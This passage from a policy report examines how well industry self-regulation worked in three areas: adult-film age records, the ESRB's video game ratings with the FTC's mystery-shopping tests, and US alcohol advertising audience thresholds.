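By 2004 about 1,200 performers took monthly tests for HIV, chlamydia, gonorrhea and syphilis and had to show producers the results before filming, according to a New York Times report that Calvert and Richards cite. Most went to the Adult Industry Medical Health Care Foundation in the San Fernando Valley, the center of the business. Some producers kept the results with their age records. When Joyner's team found test results there, it asked the companies to remove them, because the files were supposed to contain only proof of age.

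In April 2004, the newspaper reported on HIV cases that had shut the industry down. The trade still relied on testing in 2021, when the Free Speech Coalition's PASS program required COVID-19 tests even for vaccinated performers.

### How the two systems fared

As written, Section 2257 covers almost all sexually explicit images, including those that couples make for themselves. In practice the FBI inspected only commercial producers who made their own films, and it made 29 visits, compared with a list of 1,200 companies. Industry testing reached about 1,200 performers in 2004, but it is unclear what share of all performers that was.

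The age records were incomplete but mostly real, and companies that failed an inspection could usually fix their files within days. The FBI's visits provide no similar evidence about testing, because Joyner considered the test results private and did not want to see them.

Companies kept age records after the FBI stopped inspecting them, partly because the penalties remained and partly because business partners wanted the paperwork. The trade was still requiring tests of performers in 2021, 17 years after the HIV cases of 2004.

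It is unknown whether the age-record law reduced the number of minors in adult films. Inspections found none, but they began 18 years after the law passed, so they can't show whether the number had fallen. The coalition maintains that the rules neither detect nor deter child pornography. The best evidence against that view is the *Girls Gone Wild* case, which involved both missing records and footage of minors. HIV cases stopped filming in 2004 despite the industry's monthly tests, and it is unknown how many infections the tests prevented.

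## Video game ratings and the shop counter, 1993 to 2013

American video game companies founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 to put age ratings on their products before Congress could create a body to do it. Between 2000 and 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, regularly tested whether shops enforced the ratings, an outside check that the comic book and liquor codes lacked. It sent teenagers to try to buy games rated M, for Mature, which the board considers suitable for people aged 17 and older. In 2000, 85 percent of them succeeded, compared with 13 percent in 2012.

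### A bill in the Senate

In 1993 the rival console makers Sega and Nintendo each had a version of *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out an opponent's spine. Nintendo removed the death scenes and replaced the blood with green goo. Sega's bloodier version outsold Nintendo's by a wide margin, according to Mental Floss' *‘Finish Him!’*, and Senator Joseph Lieberman still criticized Nintendo at a Senate hearing on December 9. Nintendo had lost sales by toning down the game and got no credit for it, so console makers had little reason to do the same on their own.

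Just before the hearing, Sega, Nintendo and the Software Publishers Association, which represented computer game makers, announced that they had agreed in principle on a common rating system. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 3* calls the timing an obvious ploy, but some companies had been working toward such a system for months.

In February 1994, Lieberman and two other Democrats introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* (U.S. Senate, 1994), which would have set up a commission of five presidential appointees to help the industry develop voluntary ratings. After a year, the commission could have ordered manufacturers and sellers to tell buyers about violence and sex in games. It would have closed at the end of 1996, or earlier if it found the industry's own system adequate. The bill would also have exempted the companies' talks about ratings from antitrust law, but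 not any boycott that resulted.

The bill did not restrict who could buy a game, so the industry could stop it with labels alone. Lieberman and Senator Herbert Kohl promised to withdraw it if game makers policed themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994).

The console companies formed a trade association that April. In *Part 3* of an oral history that the ratings board asked him to write, Harris (2019) describes how the companies chose a ratings system. The film industry's association, which had replaced its Production Code with age ratings in 1968, offered to rate games too. The game companies declined, partly because film studios ran the association and competed with games for people's leisure time. Nintendo would not adopt Sega's existing ratings. The companies instead hired Arthur Pober, an expert in child education who had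 helped design Sega's system, to build a new one.

On July 29, 1994, video game makers presented their rating plan at another Senate hearing, where Lieberman called the day a turning point. Computer game makers presented a rival plan, under which each company would answer questions about its own games and attest that the answers were honest, but nobody would review the games. The senators were more critical of this plan, according to Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes*.

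The ESRB opened in September, and for a time nobody knew which rating system would survive. According to *Part 4* of the same history (Harris, 2020), Sony settled the matter when it entered the console business and required an ESRB rating for every PlayStation game. The PlayStation then became the console that publishers most wanted to reach. Toys R Us and Wal-Mart, the two largest sellers of video games, had also promised to stock only rated games, but a Wal-Mart official said in 1994 that asking every buyer for proof of age would probably be "cumbersome."

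### From the questionnaire to the shelf

A publisher that wants a rating for a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about its violence, sex, language, gambling and other content, and sends a video of typical play that must include the most extreme scenes. At least three trained raters watch the video, then recommend an age category and short descriptions of the content. The ESRB keeps the raters' names secret and forbids them any ties to the industry. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and submit it again, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*.

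The raters do not play the games, because many take 50 hours or more to finish. Staff test some games after release, usually for four or five hours, as two of them explain in the ESRB's *Part 6*. The system therefore depends on publishers to disclose their games' content. A contract also binds publishers of boxed games to the industry's advertising rules, and since 2000 the board has had a system of penalty points, fines and corrective orders. It issued several hundred citations between July 2006 and December 2008, about 80 percent of them for technical faults.

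The ratings are voluntary, but all console makers require them, as do some shops and online stores, according to the ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A publisher that refused a rating would lose access to the consoles and much of the retail trade.

The effect of a rating also depended on shops and console makers. The two highest categories are only a year apart, with M for people 17 and older and Adults Only (AO) for those 18 and older. But Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo did not allow AO games on their consoles, and many chain stores refused to stock them, as bit-tech's *The Ratings Game* noted. An AO rating therefore kept a game out of most of the market, although the board had no power to ban anything. Publishers usually cut enough content to get an M. The makers of *The Punisher*, a violent game based on a comic book, did so after the board first rated it AO.

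### The hidden scene in San Andreas

In 2005 a hacker found unfinished code for an interactive sex scene on the disc of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, an M-rated game about street gangs. Players could not reach the scene in normal play, and the publisher had not shown it to the raters. The ratings board changed the rating to AO (Adults Only), and shops pulled the game from their shelves, according to Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022).

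The case exposed a weakness in the rating process, since a few hours of testing would never have found a scene that players could not reach. Watching more video would not have solved the problem, so the board increased the penalties for hiding content. Publishers must now disclose even locked content if it affects the rating. CheatCC, a gaming website, reported that in 2006 the board raised its maximum fine to $1 million and threatened to stop rating games for repeat offenders. Eric Holder, who later became attorney general, helped draft the policy.

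Politicians drew a harsher conclusion and later proposed a federal bill that would have punished shops for selling M or AO games to minors, with a fine of $5,000 or 500 hours of community service for each repeat offense. The bill would also have had the FTC investigate whether the board rated games properly, according to Game Developer, a trade publication.

The withdrawal from shops probably hurt the publisher more than any fine the board could then have imposed. Comic book wholesalers had similar power over publishers in the 1950s, but they refused unapproved comics altogether. Game shops still sold M-rated games, which left publishers a large adult market.

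### Sending teenagers to the counter

A rating on a box keeps a game from a child only if a parent reads it or a cashier acts on it. In September 2000 the FTC reported that makers of games, films and music routinely advertised violent products to people under 17. According to the *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*, the findings surprised even some company executives. The 2000 report also included the first round of mystery shopping.

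The method changed little over the next twelve years. A contractor recruited testers aged 13 to 16 and checked their ages. Parents drove them to a shop but stayed out of the purchase. Each tester tried to buy a listed title, such as *Halo 3* or *Grand Theft Auto IV*, and recorded whether the cashier asked their age and whether the sale went through. Testers who were refused bought something else so that a receipt would prove the visit. The 2003 round covered 899 shops and theaters in 39 states, according to the FTC's *Results of Nationwide Undercover Survey Released* (2003). By 2009 a round consisted of 1,250 visits, 250 for each type of product.

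The table gives the percentage of testers who managed to buy each product.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85 | 78 | 69 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 46 | 48 | 36 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 33 | 24 |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81 | 71 | 47 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| Unrated DVDs of R-rated films | – | – | – | 71 | 51 | 58 | 47 | 30 |
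| CDs with explicit lyrics | 85 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 56 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

Game retailers went from tied for worst to best at checking buyers' ages. The share of testers asked their age when they tried to buy an M-rated game rose from 15 percent in 2000 to 80 percent in 2009.

Part of the improvement after 2006 came from a change in where the testers went. Until then they went to the nearest shop. In a games-only round from October 2005 to January 2006, they visited 306 branches of national chains and 100 local or regional sellers. The chains sold to 35 percent of the testers and the smaller sellers to 63 percent, according to the FTC. From 2008 the agency assigned visits to chains by market share, which left the small sellers out of the sample. All 253 game visits that year went to eight chains, and all 250 in 2009 went to seven.

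A fairer comparison is between the 20 percent of 2008 and the 35 percent that the chains alone scored in 2006. The improvement is still large, and the big chains sold most boxed games, but the later rounds did not measure independent shops.

### Why cashiers refused games but sold the DVD

The chains that refused to sell games to children often sold them films and music, and any explanation has to account for that difference within the same shops. The FTC (2008) reported that in 2008 Best Buy turned away 80 percent of testers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but only 38 percent of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD and 17 percent of those who tried to buy an unrated one. In 2012, according to the FTC, Target refused all 37 testers who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent.

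Market concentration helps to explain why reform was possible, since seven or eight companies are easier to persuade than thousands of shopkeepers. The gap between chains and small sellers in 2006 fits this explanation. But a handful of chains also dominated sales of DVDs and CDs, so concentration doesn't fully explain why games did better. Neither does publicity. Toys R Us sold a game to 8 of 18 testers in 2009, the worst result of any chain, and to only 3 of 31 in the next round. But Target's poor DVD results appeared in the same reports, and its rate of DVD sales to testers barely changed between 2008 and early 2011.

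Stores had stricter policies for games than for DVDs. All eight big game sellers that the FTC surveyed in 2009 had a rule against selling M-rated games to children under 17, and seven had cash registers that prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Only three of the seven big DVD chains in the survey had a rule for R-rated or unrated discs (FTC, *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children*, 2009). But a rule and a prompt were not enough by themselves. Kmart had both for explicit CDs and still sold them to 67 percent of testers in 2009.

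The games industry also checked shops between the FTC's visits. In 2006 the ratings board and the large retailers set up the ESRB Retail Council, whose members agreed to mystery shopping twice a year. Its November 2008 audit found that shops refused to sell to 80 percent of testers, the same figure the FTC found a few months later. In an ESRB statement (2013), Patricia Vance, the board's president, gave the council part of the credit for the results.

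Game retailers had strong reasons to enforce the ratings. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported that by 2006 many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban sales of violent or sexually explicit games to minors, arguing that shops were not enforcing the ratings. The FTC's next figures would strengthen or weaken that argument. Refusing children also cost shops little, since M-rated games made up 16 percent of units sold in 2008, three quarters of players were adults, and a child who was turned away could come back with a parent. The film business had more to lose from enforcing ratings, because unrated DVDs outsold the rated versions by as much as eight to one and some advertisements promoted a film's lack of a rating.

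The threat of legislation probably explains why the game trade acted while the other two lagged, and the low cost and small number of chains explain why it succeeded. Sales to testers fell most sharply, from 69 to 42 percent and then to 20 percent, in the years when lawmakers were pressing hardest. The timing alone doesn't show that this pressure caused the falls, and the change in sampling makes the second fall harder to interpret.

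### The Supreme Court removes the threat

In 2005 California passed a law against selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The trade associations for retailers and game publishers sued, and the courts blocked the law before it took effect. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

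Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion treated games as speech with the same protection as books and films. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the test courts later used to strike down parts of the age-records law for adult films. California's law failed because the state could not show that violent games harm minors and had not restricted other violent entertainment.

The industry's code helped defeat the law. Scalia wrote that the ESRB system "does much to ensure that minors cannot purchase seriously violent games." He relied on the 2009 finding that shops refused 80 percent of testers, and he did not think closing the remaining gap was a compelling purpose. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, pointed out that the same figures showed one in five children could still buy an M-rated game, and close to half could at one national chain.

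After the ruling, legislators could no longer credibly threaten to ban sales. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, firms restrain themselves to prevent a law, so game sellers should have relaxed their enforcement. But in the next round of mystery shopping, about a year later, from April to June 2012, the rate was still 13 percent. The chains had already set up their registers and trained their staff, so continuing to refuse children took very little extra effort. Legal pressure may have been necessary to create the habit but not to keep it going, at least for a year. The FTC then stopped testing, so its data can't show whether the habit lasted longer.

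### When the shop became a download

The FTC's tests covered only physical shops, as Digital Trends pointed out at the time, and customers were already moving elsewhere. In 2009 the agency checked six retailers' websites and found that all six would sell an M-rated game to someone paying with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash. Three asked buyers to confirm their age or showed a warning, but nothing stopped a child from lying. In November 2009 the board's website listed only 75 rated games for mobile phones, while Apple's App Store alone had thousands of games.

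Three raters watching a video of each game could not keep up with that volume. In 2011 the board began using a computer to score publishers' questionnaires for downloadable console games, and promised to test each game within 24 to 48 hours of its release, according to Digital Trends. In 2013 the ESRB and rating bodies in other countries founded the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which extended the method to whole stores. A developer answers one set of questions, and the system immediately assigns an age category and descriptions of the content. Customers see the result as a rating from their own region's authority, so Americans see an ESRB label.

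Google Play and Nintendo's online store adopted IARC in 2015, Microsoft's Windows store in 2016 and PlayStation's in 2018. Other stores joined in the years up to 2025. Apple has its own ratings. The IARC form also covers features such as in-game purchases, which became important in the dispute over loot boxes.

This is close to the plan that the senators criticized in 1994, because developers describe their own products and no human rater sees them before release. But the board can check a game after release and correct a wrong rating in every participating store at once. Correction is quicker than recalling boxes, and the board treats it as the main sanction for downloads. The $1 million fine applies to boxed games, and the board only encourages publishers of downloads to follow its advertising rules.

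IARC took over the work of the raters but not the cashier's job of checking a buyer's age. On a console or phone, the age on the buyer's account and the parental controls determine whether a child can download an M-rated game, and they work only if a parent has set them up and the child has not used a false birth date. A tester could check this as easily as visiting a shop, but no public agency appears to have done so on the scale of the FTC's surveys. The board says that members of its Retail Council still run regular mystery shops. But in 2026 it was still telling parents on its website that shops stop 87 percent of children who try to buy an M-rated game, a figure that dates from the FTC's last rounds, in 2010–11 and 2012.

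### How far the game ratings held

Almost all boxed console games were rated, because publishers could not get a game onto a console without a rating. Enforcement at the counter was strong at the big chains but weak among small sellers when the FTC last tested them. Through IARC, the labels have since spread to far more games than the board ever rated by hand, but with fewer obligations for each.

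Shops' compliance is better documented than compliance with any other code described so far, and the evidence comes from an outside agency, the FTC. Compliance with the advertising rules was also high, but those rules were lenient. On television, they barred advertisements for M-rated games only from programs where people under 17 made up at least 35 percent of the audience. The FTC found no breaches between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., but a few advertisements appeared on MTV shows where teenagers were more than a fifth of viewers. Online, the limit was 45 percent. In 2008, 8 of 20 top-selling M-rated games were advertised on websites highly popular with children or teenagers, down from all 20 in a similar check in 2006.

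The rating system has lasted more than thirty years, through a scandal, a change of technology and the end of the legal threat. Shops took about a decade to establish the practice of refusing sales to children, and the public evidence that they kept to it ends in 2012.

The code made it harder for a child to buy an M-rated game alone at a big chain. The surveys did not measure how many children played such games, which they could get from parents, older siblings or friends. In a 2025 survey that the board cites, 83 percent of parents whose children play games knew about the ratings, and 77 percent regularly checked them before buying. It is harder to establish whether children were better off, because the research that California put before the Supreme Court did not show that the games harmed them.

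## Alcohol advertising codes and their audience thresholds, 1996 to 2026

After American distillers ended their ban on broadcast advertising in 1996, they followed the same kind of rule as brewers, which required adults of drinking age to make up a set share of the audience. That share was half in the 1990s and is now 73.8 percent for both beer and spirits. Each time the FTC checked after 2000, companies had met the rule for more than 90 percent of their advertisements or spending. Yet *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, a study from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on television rose by 71 percent between 2001 and 2009. Exposure could rise even when companies complied because the rule limits the proportion of minors in an audience, not their number.

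### What the codes forbid

The Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS) has had a code since 1934. Brewers adopted their own a few years later, and winemakers also have one. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) covers everything its members sell, including beer and wine, as well as spirits from nonmember companies. According to the Beer Institute (2026), the brewers' code has covered nonalcoholic beer since January 2026.

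Under the distillers' code, models must be at least 25 and look at least 21. Advertisements may not show drinking games, or people drinking before they drive, swim or ski. They may not suggest that alcohol brings social or athletic success, or use sexual success as a selling point. Companies may not put billboards within 500 feet of a school or place of worship, or buy the naming rights to a college stadium.

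The rule on appeal to minors bars an advertisement only if it appeals "primarily" to people under 21, meaning that it attracts them more than it attracts adults. Santa Claus is therefore off limits, but most music, sport and humor is allowed. Coors had an outside body judge complaints under its own advertising pledge. The body rejected a complaint about a song that was supposedly popular with teenagers because data showed that the singer's fans were mostly older adults.

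Companies have a commercial reason to advertise to people just over the legal drinking age. The FTC's *Alcohol Marketing and Advertising* (2003) describes a company that aimed a new brand at people aged 25 and older, as the agency had suggested. The launch was disappointing, marketers blamed the "handcuffs" of the brand's mature packaging, and the company added 21- to 24-year-olds to its target. Other companies told the agency that many drinkers have settled on a brand by 25. An advertisement that appeals to 21-year-olds will probably also appeal to many 19-year-olds.

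### From half the audience to 73.8 percent

In 1999 the codes required only that more than half of an audience be 21 or older. Since about 30 percent of Americans were under 21, a program could have a disproportionately young audience and still qualify. Many companies did not meet even this standard. Only half of those the FTC examined could show that nearly all their advertisements had met it, and a quarter had not obtained the data to check.

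The FTC asked for a higher standard, and in 2003 the brewers and distillers adopted a threshold of 70 percent, the adult share of the population in the 2000 census. They have since raised it as the adult share in the census grew, to 71.6 percent in 2011. The Beer Institute (2022) moved to 73.6 percent and then to 73.8, which DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices* (2023) also uses.

Before buying time on a television program, a company's media buyer looks up the ages of the program's audience over the previous two quarters. If enough viewers were adults, the advertisement can run. Twice a year the company audits a random sample of past advertisements and corrects its future buying if some missed the threshold. Under the distillers' code, an advertisement that misses the threshold still counts as compliant if the company had good reason to expect it to meet the threshold and carries out the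 audits and corrections.

The FTC applied a stricter measure by ordering the largest companies to report who had actually been in the audience for each advertisement. The table gives the results as percentages. The 2002 figure is a share of spending on brands whose target included 21-year-olds.

| | 2002 | First half of 2006 | First half of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required adult share | 50 | 70 | 70 |
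| Advertisements that met it | 99 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Share of all viewings that came from those advertisements | – | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Adults in the combined audience | – | 86.2 | 85.4 |

Most of the placements that missed the audience threshold were in small outlets such as local radio, where audience estimates rest on small samples and fluctuate. Some of these misses were avoidable. The FTC (2008) found that some company staff did not understand the audience data well enough to notice problems in it.

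These results are good, but the 2006 figures cover only television, radio and print, which took just over 36 percent of the companies' promotional spending in 2005. Much of the rest went on store displays, sponsorships, giveaways and billboards. The threshold was also easy to meet. In *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), the FTC calculated that the industry's increase from 70 to 71.6 percent would have forced companies to move only 1.7 percent of their 2011 advertisements. A threshold of 75 percent would have forced them to move about 12 percent of their 2006 advertisements.

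The rule is even looser for magazines. Television ratings count everyone aged two and over, but magazine surveys usually start at age 12, and the distillers' code accepts surveys that start at 18 when those are unavailable. People under 21 make up about 15 percent of Americans aged 12 and over, and about 5 percent of those aged 18 and over. A magazine can therefore meet the threshold even if teenagers make up a much larger share of its readers than of the population.

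### Two television shows

Suppose a whiskey company runs a commercial on a show with 1 million viewers, 35 percent of them under 21. Adults make up 65 percent of the audience, too few to meet the code, and the commercial reaches 350,000 viewers under 21. If the company moves the commercial to a show with 10 million viewers, 25 percent of them under 21, the commercial complies with the code but reaches 2.5 million viewers under 21, about seven times as many.

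The example leaves out the price. A spot on the bigger show would cost more, perhaps ten times as much. For the same money, the company could have run ten spots on the small show, and minors would have seen them 3.5 million times. On a fixed budget, the threshold reduces young people's exposure because more of each dollar is spent reaching adults. Exposure rises only if companies pay to reach more viewers overall, which the codes allow. Companies did so in the 2000s, particularly distillers, who spent heavily on cable television, and the CDC study attributes most of the 71 percent rise to this.

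The FTC made a similar point in 2008, when critics wanted a threshold of 85 percent. It warned that a company could respond by advertising on more programs, so that "total underage exposure could increase" even if each program met the standard. It also noted that the critics' version counted only viewers aged 12 and over, so a program could have any number of younger children in its audience. The agency kept the 70 percent threshold, although its argument about total exposure applies equally to that threshold.

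A stricter threshold would still remove some advertising from the shows that young people like best. The CDC study of such programs in 25 large television markets in 2010 found that nearly a quarter of their alcohol advertisements had local audiences that were more than 30 percent underage, a much higher share than the FTC reported for television as a whole. Removing those advertisements would have cut young people's exposure on these programs by a third, and a 15 percent limit would have cut it by 54 percent. Both estimates assume that companies would not have run the advertisements elsewhere.

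Full compliance would have made less difference to underage exposure on cable television as a whole. In 2017 and 2018 underage viewers saw alcohol advertisements on cable 28.5 billion times, according to *Too young to pour*, a review of research on underage drinking. Only 651 million of those viewings, or 2.3 percent, broke the industry's rule.

Rules about time slots and channels can also leave minors exposed to alcohol advertising. *Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements*, a study of Japanese television, found that companies strictly obeyed their own ban on alcohol commercials before 6 p.m. However, Japanese adolescents mostly watch television with their families between 6 and 11 p.m. Putting such rules into law does not solve the problem. Chinese regulations keep alcohol commercials off children's channels, but *Estimated Exposure to Televised Alcohol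 Advertisements Among Children and Adolescents* found that minors were likely to see them on general channels.

### What 96 publications found

*Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017), the broadest assessment of the codes, reviewed 96 publications from many countries. Nineteen tested advertisements against a specific code, 25 analyzed content without reference to a code, and 57 measured exposure (a few belong to more than one group). Young people's exposure had risen over time even as companies complied better with the audience thresholds. Of the 19 studies that tested a code, 15 concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it worked.

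The finding on exposure is firmer than the one on content because it doesn't depend on interpreting vague rules. Five of the content studies started with advertisements that the researchers already suspected, and unsurprisingly found breaches in all of them. Studies with broader samples found breaches in 12 to 86 percent of television commercials and 0 to 52 percent of magazine advertisements. Three American magazine studies put the rate at 4 percent or less, while a study of beer commercials on American television put it at 35 to 74 percent. Another American study found rates of 60 to 100 percent, depending on how it counted a breach.

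The content rules probably fail often on television and seldom in American magazines, though much depends on who judges compliance. Noel and colleagues think that public health professionals and young people should have a say, and that the word "primarily" gives companies an excuse for content that minors like. They note that their review included only work in English and that the reports from outside academic journals met few of their quality criteria.

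### Who rules on a complaint

The distillers' review board consists of at least five senior people from member companies, and outside advisers give their opinions if it can't reach a majority. When the board finds a breach, it urges the company to change or withdraw the advertisement, but it cannot impose a fine. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DISCUS Gives Emodka Vodka a Thumbs Down* reported that the board ruled against Emodka, a vodka in a yellow ball decorated like an emoji, after public complaints. Members complied with every adverse ruling in the periods the FTC examined.

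The brewers' board is made up of outsiders and looks more independent, but few complaints reach it. Under the Beer Institute's *Advertising & Marketing Code*, a complaint goes first to the brewer, and the complainant has to ask again to get a ruling. Between 2006 and 2014 the institute received 14 complaints from watchdog groups and citizens, and the board upheld one, against an online advertisement for Sparks, an alcoholic energy drink. Nine alcohol companies received 14,829 complaints directly in 2001 and 2002, though only 305 concerned appeal to minors.

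Noel and Babor, in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?*, reviewed research on complaint procedures in several countries. The most direct tests came from Australia, where researchers complained about advertisements that panels had judged to break the code. The advertising industry's complaints body rejected 15 of 16 such complaints in 1986 and 1987, and all 14 in 2004 and 2005. In five European countries, advertising committees upheld 24 percent of 199 complaints. They upheld only 5 of 47 complaints about advertisements that panels of young people had found attractive.

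These tests assume that the panels read the codes correctly, which the industry would dispute. But honest disagreement alone doesn't easily explain rejecting nearly everything that outsiders consider a clear breach.

In the United States, the Marin Institute, a group critical of the industry, studied the rulings of the distillers' review board from 2004 to 2007. Complaints from inside the industry were 12.7 times more likely to succeed than other complaints. The board was also three times more likely to rule against a company with no representative on it. FTC figures for 2006 show a similar gap. The board upheld 4 of 12 complaints against members and 8 of 10 against outsiders. The board may favor members, but members also have lawyers who know the code, and these companies may break it less often.

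Delay is another weakness, since a campaign may be over before a board rules on it. In 2025 the distillers added a faster route, in which a company that fixes a problem within three business days avoids a formal ruling. The association publishes the number of these cases but not the companies' names. Bad advertisements may therefore come down sooner, but the public will learn less about who ran them.

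### Britain's shops and Australia's rival panel

In Britain, the Portman Group, which drinks companies fund, has a code on the names, packaging and promotion of alcoholic drinks. If a product breaks the code, the group can ask retailers to stop stocking it, a sanction the American alcohol codes lack. A company that ignores a ruling therefore risks losing sales as well as damaging its reputation, and shops have a role similar to that of wholesalers under the Comics Code.

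A strong sanction does not guarantee fair rulings. Noel and Babor cite a report that the Portman Group dismissed a complaint about cartoon characters on bottles of Absolut vodka but upheld an apparently similar one against a small brewery. This is only one comparison, but it raises the same suspicion as the American figures.

The Advertising Standards Authority handles complaints about British advertisements. Two thirds of its 14-member council come from outside the advertising industry, and alcohol advertisements are checked before they run. The authority reported 99.7 percent compliance in 2009. A 2014 study by Searle and colleagues found that 86 percent of the British television commercials it examined breached the broadcasting code. The two figures cover different advertisements and years, but much of the gap must come from how the assessors interpreted the rules.

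Australia's alcohol industry has a code, the Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code. Two health organizations, the McCusker Centre for Action on Alcohol and Youth and Cancer Council Western Australia, set up a rival complaints panel, the Alcohol Advertising Review Board. Its 122 members came from fields such as public health, medicine, law and marketing. In 2012 and 2013 it received 200 complaints and upheld 136 of them at least in part. The industry's panel upheld 42 of the 157 complaints it reviewed between 2010 and 2012.

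People chose which panel to complain to, so the difference does not measure bias. The rival panel had no authority over advertisers, and it was hardly neutral because its sponsors wanted tighter controls on alcohol marketing. Still, it gave complainants a public second opinion, which American drinkers and parents have lacked.

### The industry's case

Saunders (2026), a lawyer for the Beer Institute, writes in *The Ad Code* that brewers adopted a code after Prohibition to regain the public's trust, and that self-regulation helps the industry avoid unnecessary laws. Courtney Armour, the distillers' chief legal officer, told Artisan Spirit (*Winter 2026*, 2026) that their code "helps us retain reputational value" and improves the trade's standing with agencies such as the FTC. Chemical companies had similar reasons for adopting Responsible Care.

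The distillers also say their code is stricter than anything the government could impose under the First Amendment. The FTC partly supports them. It has repeatedly recommended self-regulation because a law against alcohol advertising would raise serious constitutional questions.

Their best evidence is that teenagers drink less. In 2002 about a fifth of eighth graders and nearly half of twelfth graders had drunk alcohol in the previous 30 days. By 2013 the figures were 10.2 and 39.2 percent, although television advertising had increased for much of that time. Flavored malt drinks such as hard lemonade rose from 2 percent of beer advertising in 1998 to about 17 percent in 2002, while teenage drinking declined.

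Teenage drinking has many causes. If advertising were the main one, drinking should have risen, but it might still have fallen faster with fewer commercials. Experts credit much of the long decline to laws that raised the drinking age to 21. Most teenagers who drink get alcohol from friends, relatives or their own homes, which advertising codes do not cover.

The main evidence that advertising matters comes from studies that follow young people over time. Those who see more alcohol advertising tend to start drinking earlier and drink more. Noel and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional advertisement seen in a four-week period is associated with about 1 percent more drinks. In another study, cited in *Too young to pour*, 0.3 percent of underage people with no exposure to a brand's advertising drank that brand, compared with 8.7 percent of those with high exposure.

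These studies do not settle whether advertising leads teenagers to drink. Teenagers who already like drinking may watch more of the programs where the commercials run, or remember the commercials better. Following the same people over time helps with this, but it can't remove every difference in their families and friends. Comparing brands has a further problem, because advertising might persuade a teenager to switch brands without drinking more, which is all that companies say they want from adults. Advertising probably encourages some underage drinking, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody has shown that raising an audience threshold reduced underage drinking.

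### Social media and the age gate

Online advertising changed how the rule works. The distillers' current code lets a company advertise on a platform regardless of its overall audience, provided the platform can show the advertisement only to users registered as 21 or older. In principle this solves the problem of the two television shows, since no minors would see the advertisement even on a platform with a billion users, but it works only if the registered ages are true.

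The FTC estimated in 2014 that alcohol marketing on age-restricted pages and social media might have been viewed as many as 50 billion times in the first half of 2011. Its audience figures excluded these viewings because companies treated everyone who passed an age check as an adult. In surveys, as many as half of teenagers admitted lying about their age online, but nobody knew how many had claimed to be 21 to see alcohol pages.

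Brand websites usually ask for a date of birth. One company told the FTC that this turned away about 38 percent of visitors. Barry and colleagues tested 23 websites of leading American brands in 2020. All 23 refused a visitor who entered an underage birth date, but only 22 percent blocked another attempt, and more than half of the others let the visitor in with a new date. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a review of 14 studies that describes this test, concluded that the industry's age checks were largely ineffective.

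The FTC recommended stronger age checks for buying alcohol online but opposed requiring them to view advertising, because adults would have to hand over personal information to see a beer commercial. That objection is reasonable, but it leaves in place an age check that a child can pass by typing a different birth year.

The industry's own figures look much better. *Global Standards in Action* (2025), from IARD, an international body funded by alcohol producers, put full compliance with IARD's digital marketing rules at 98.2 percent in 2024. Those rules call for safeguards such as age checks, so a brand can comply even if minors get past them.

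Much online promotion also comes from people the codes do not bind. A Canadian study in the same review of digital marketing examined online posts by bars and other drinking venues. For 15 of 17 guidelines in a national advertising code, fewer than half of the venues posted content that complied. Students who drank heavily preferred the content from the less compliant venues.

Recent revisions to the alcohol codes address some social media marketing. The distillers' code covers influencers who act for a brand and calls for companies to check what users post on company pages at least every five business days. The brewers' 2026 code requires regular monitoring of influencers' posts and lets brewers ask for corrections, according to Brewbound's *BI Updates Advertising Code, Including Social Media Content Compliance Language*. A popular video can reach most of its audience well within five days.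 There appears to be no outside audit of these newer rules.

### The four tests

The codes cover most of the American alcohol market. The twelve companies that the FTC studied for its 2008 report sold about 73 percent of the country's alcohol by volume, and the distillers' board usually persuades nonmembers to comply too. The audience threshold applies to beer and wine as well as spirits, unlike the old promise to keep spirits off the air. The gaps in coverage are in bars, shops and ordinary users' posts.

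The FTC's checks found high compliance with the audience rule, but the last of them used data from 2011. *Harmful Marketing*, a review of research on marketing and health, cites a later finding by Henehan and colleagues that alcohol commercials on shows above the audience limit became more frequent between 2013 and 2018. Results on compliance with the content rules depend heavily on who judges the ads.

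The codes have lasted, and the audience threshold has only risen since 2003. No large company has openly abandoned the threshold as Seagram abandoned the broadcast ban in 1996, probably because obeying it costs so little. Pressure from the FTC also helped, and the industry raised the threshold to 70 percent and set up outside review of complaints after the agency asked for both. Later increases followed census data, and those after 2020 came years after the agency's last report.

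The codes have probably not protected minors much. They kept some advertising off programs with unusually young audiences, which would have lowered young people's exposure if companies had kept their advertising budgets fixed. Companies did not, and young people saw far more alcohol commercials in 2009 than in 2001. Exposure has since declined slightly, but there is no good evidence that the codes caused the decline or reduced underage drinking.

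## Loot boxes, 2016 to 2026

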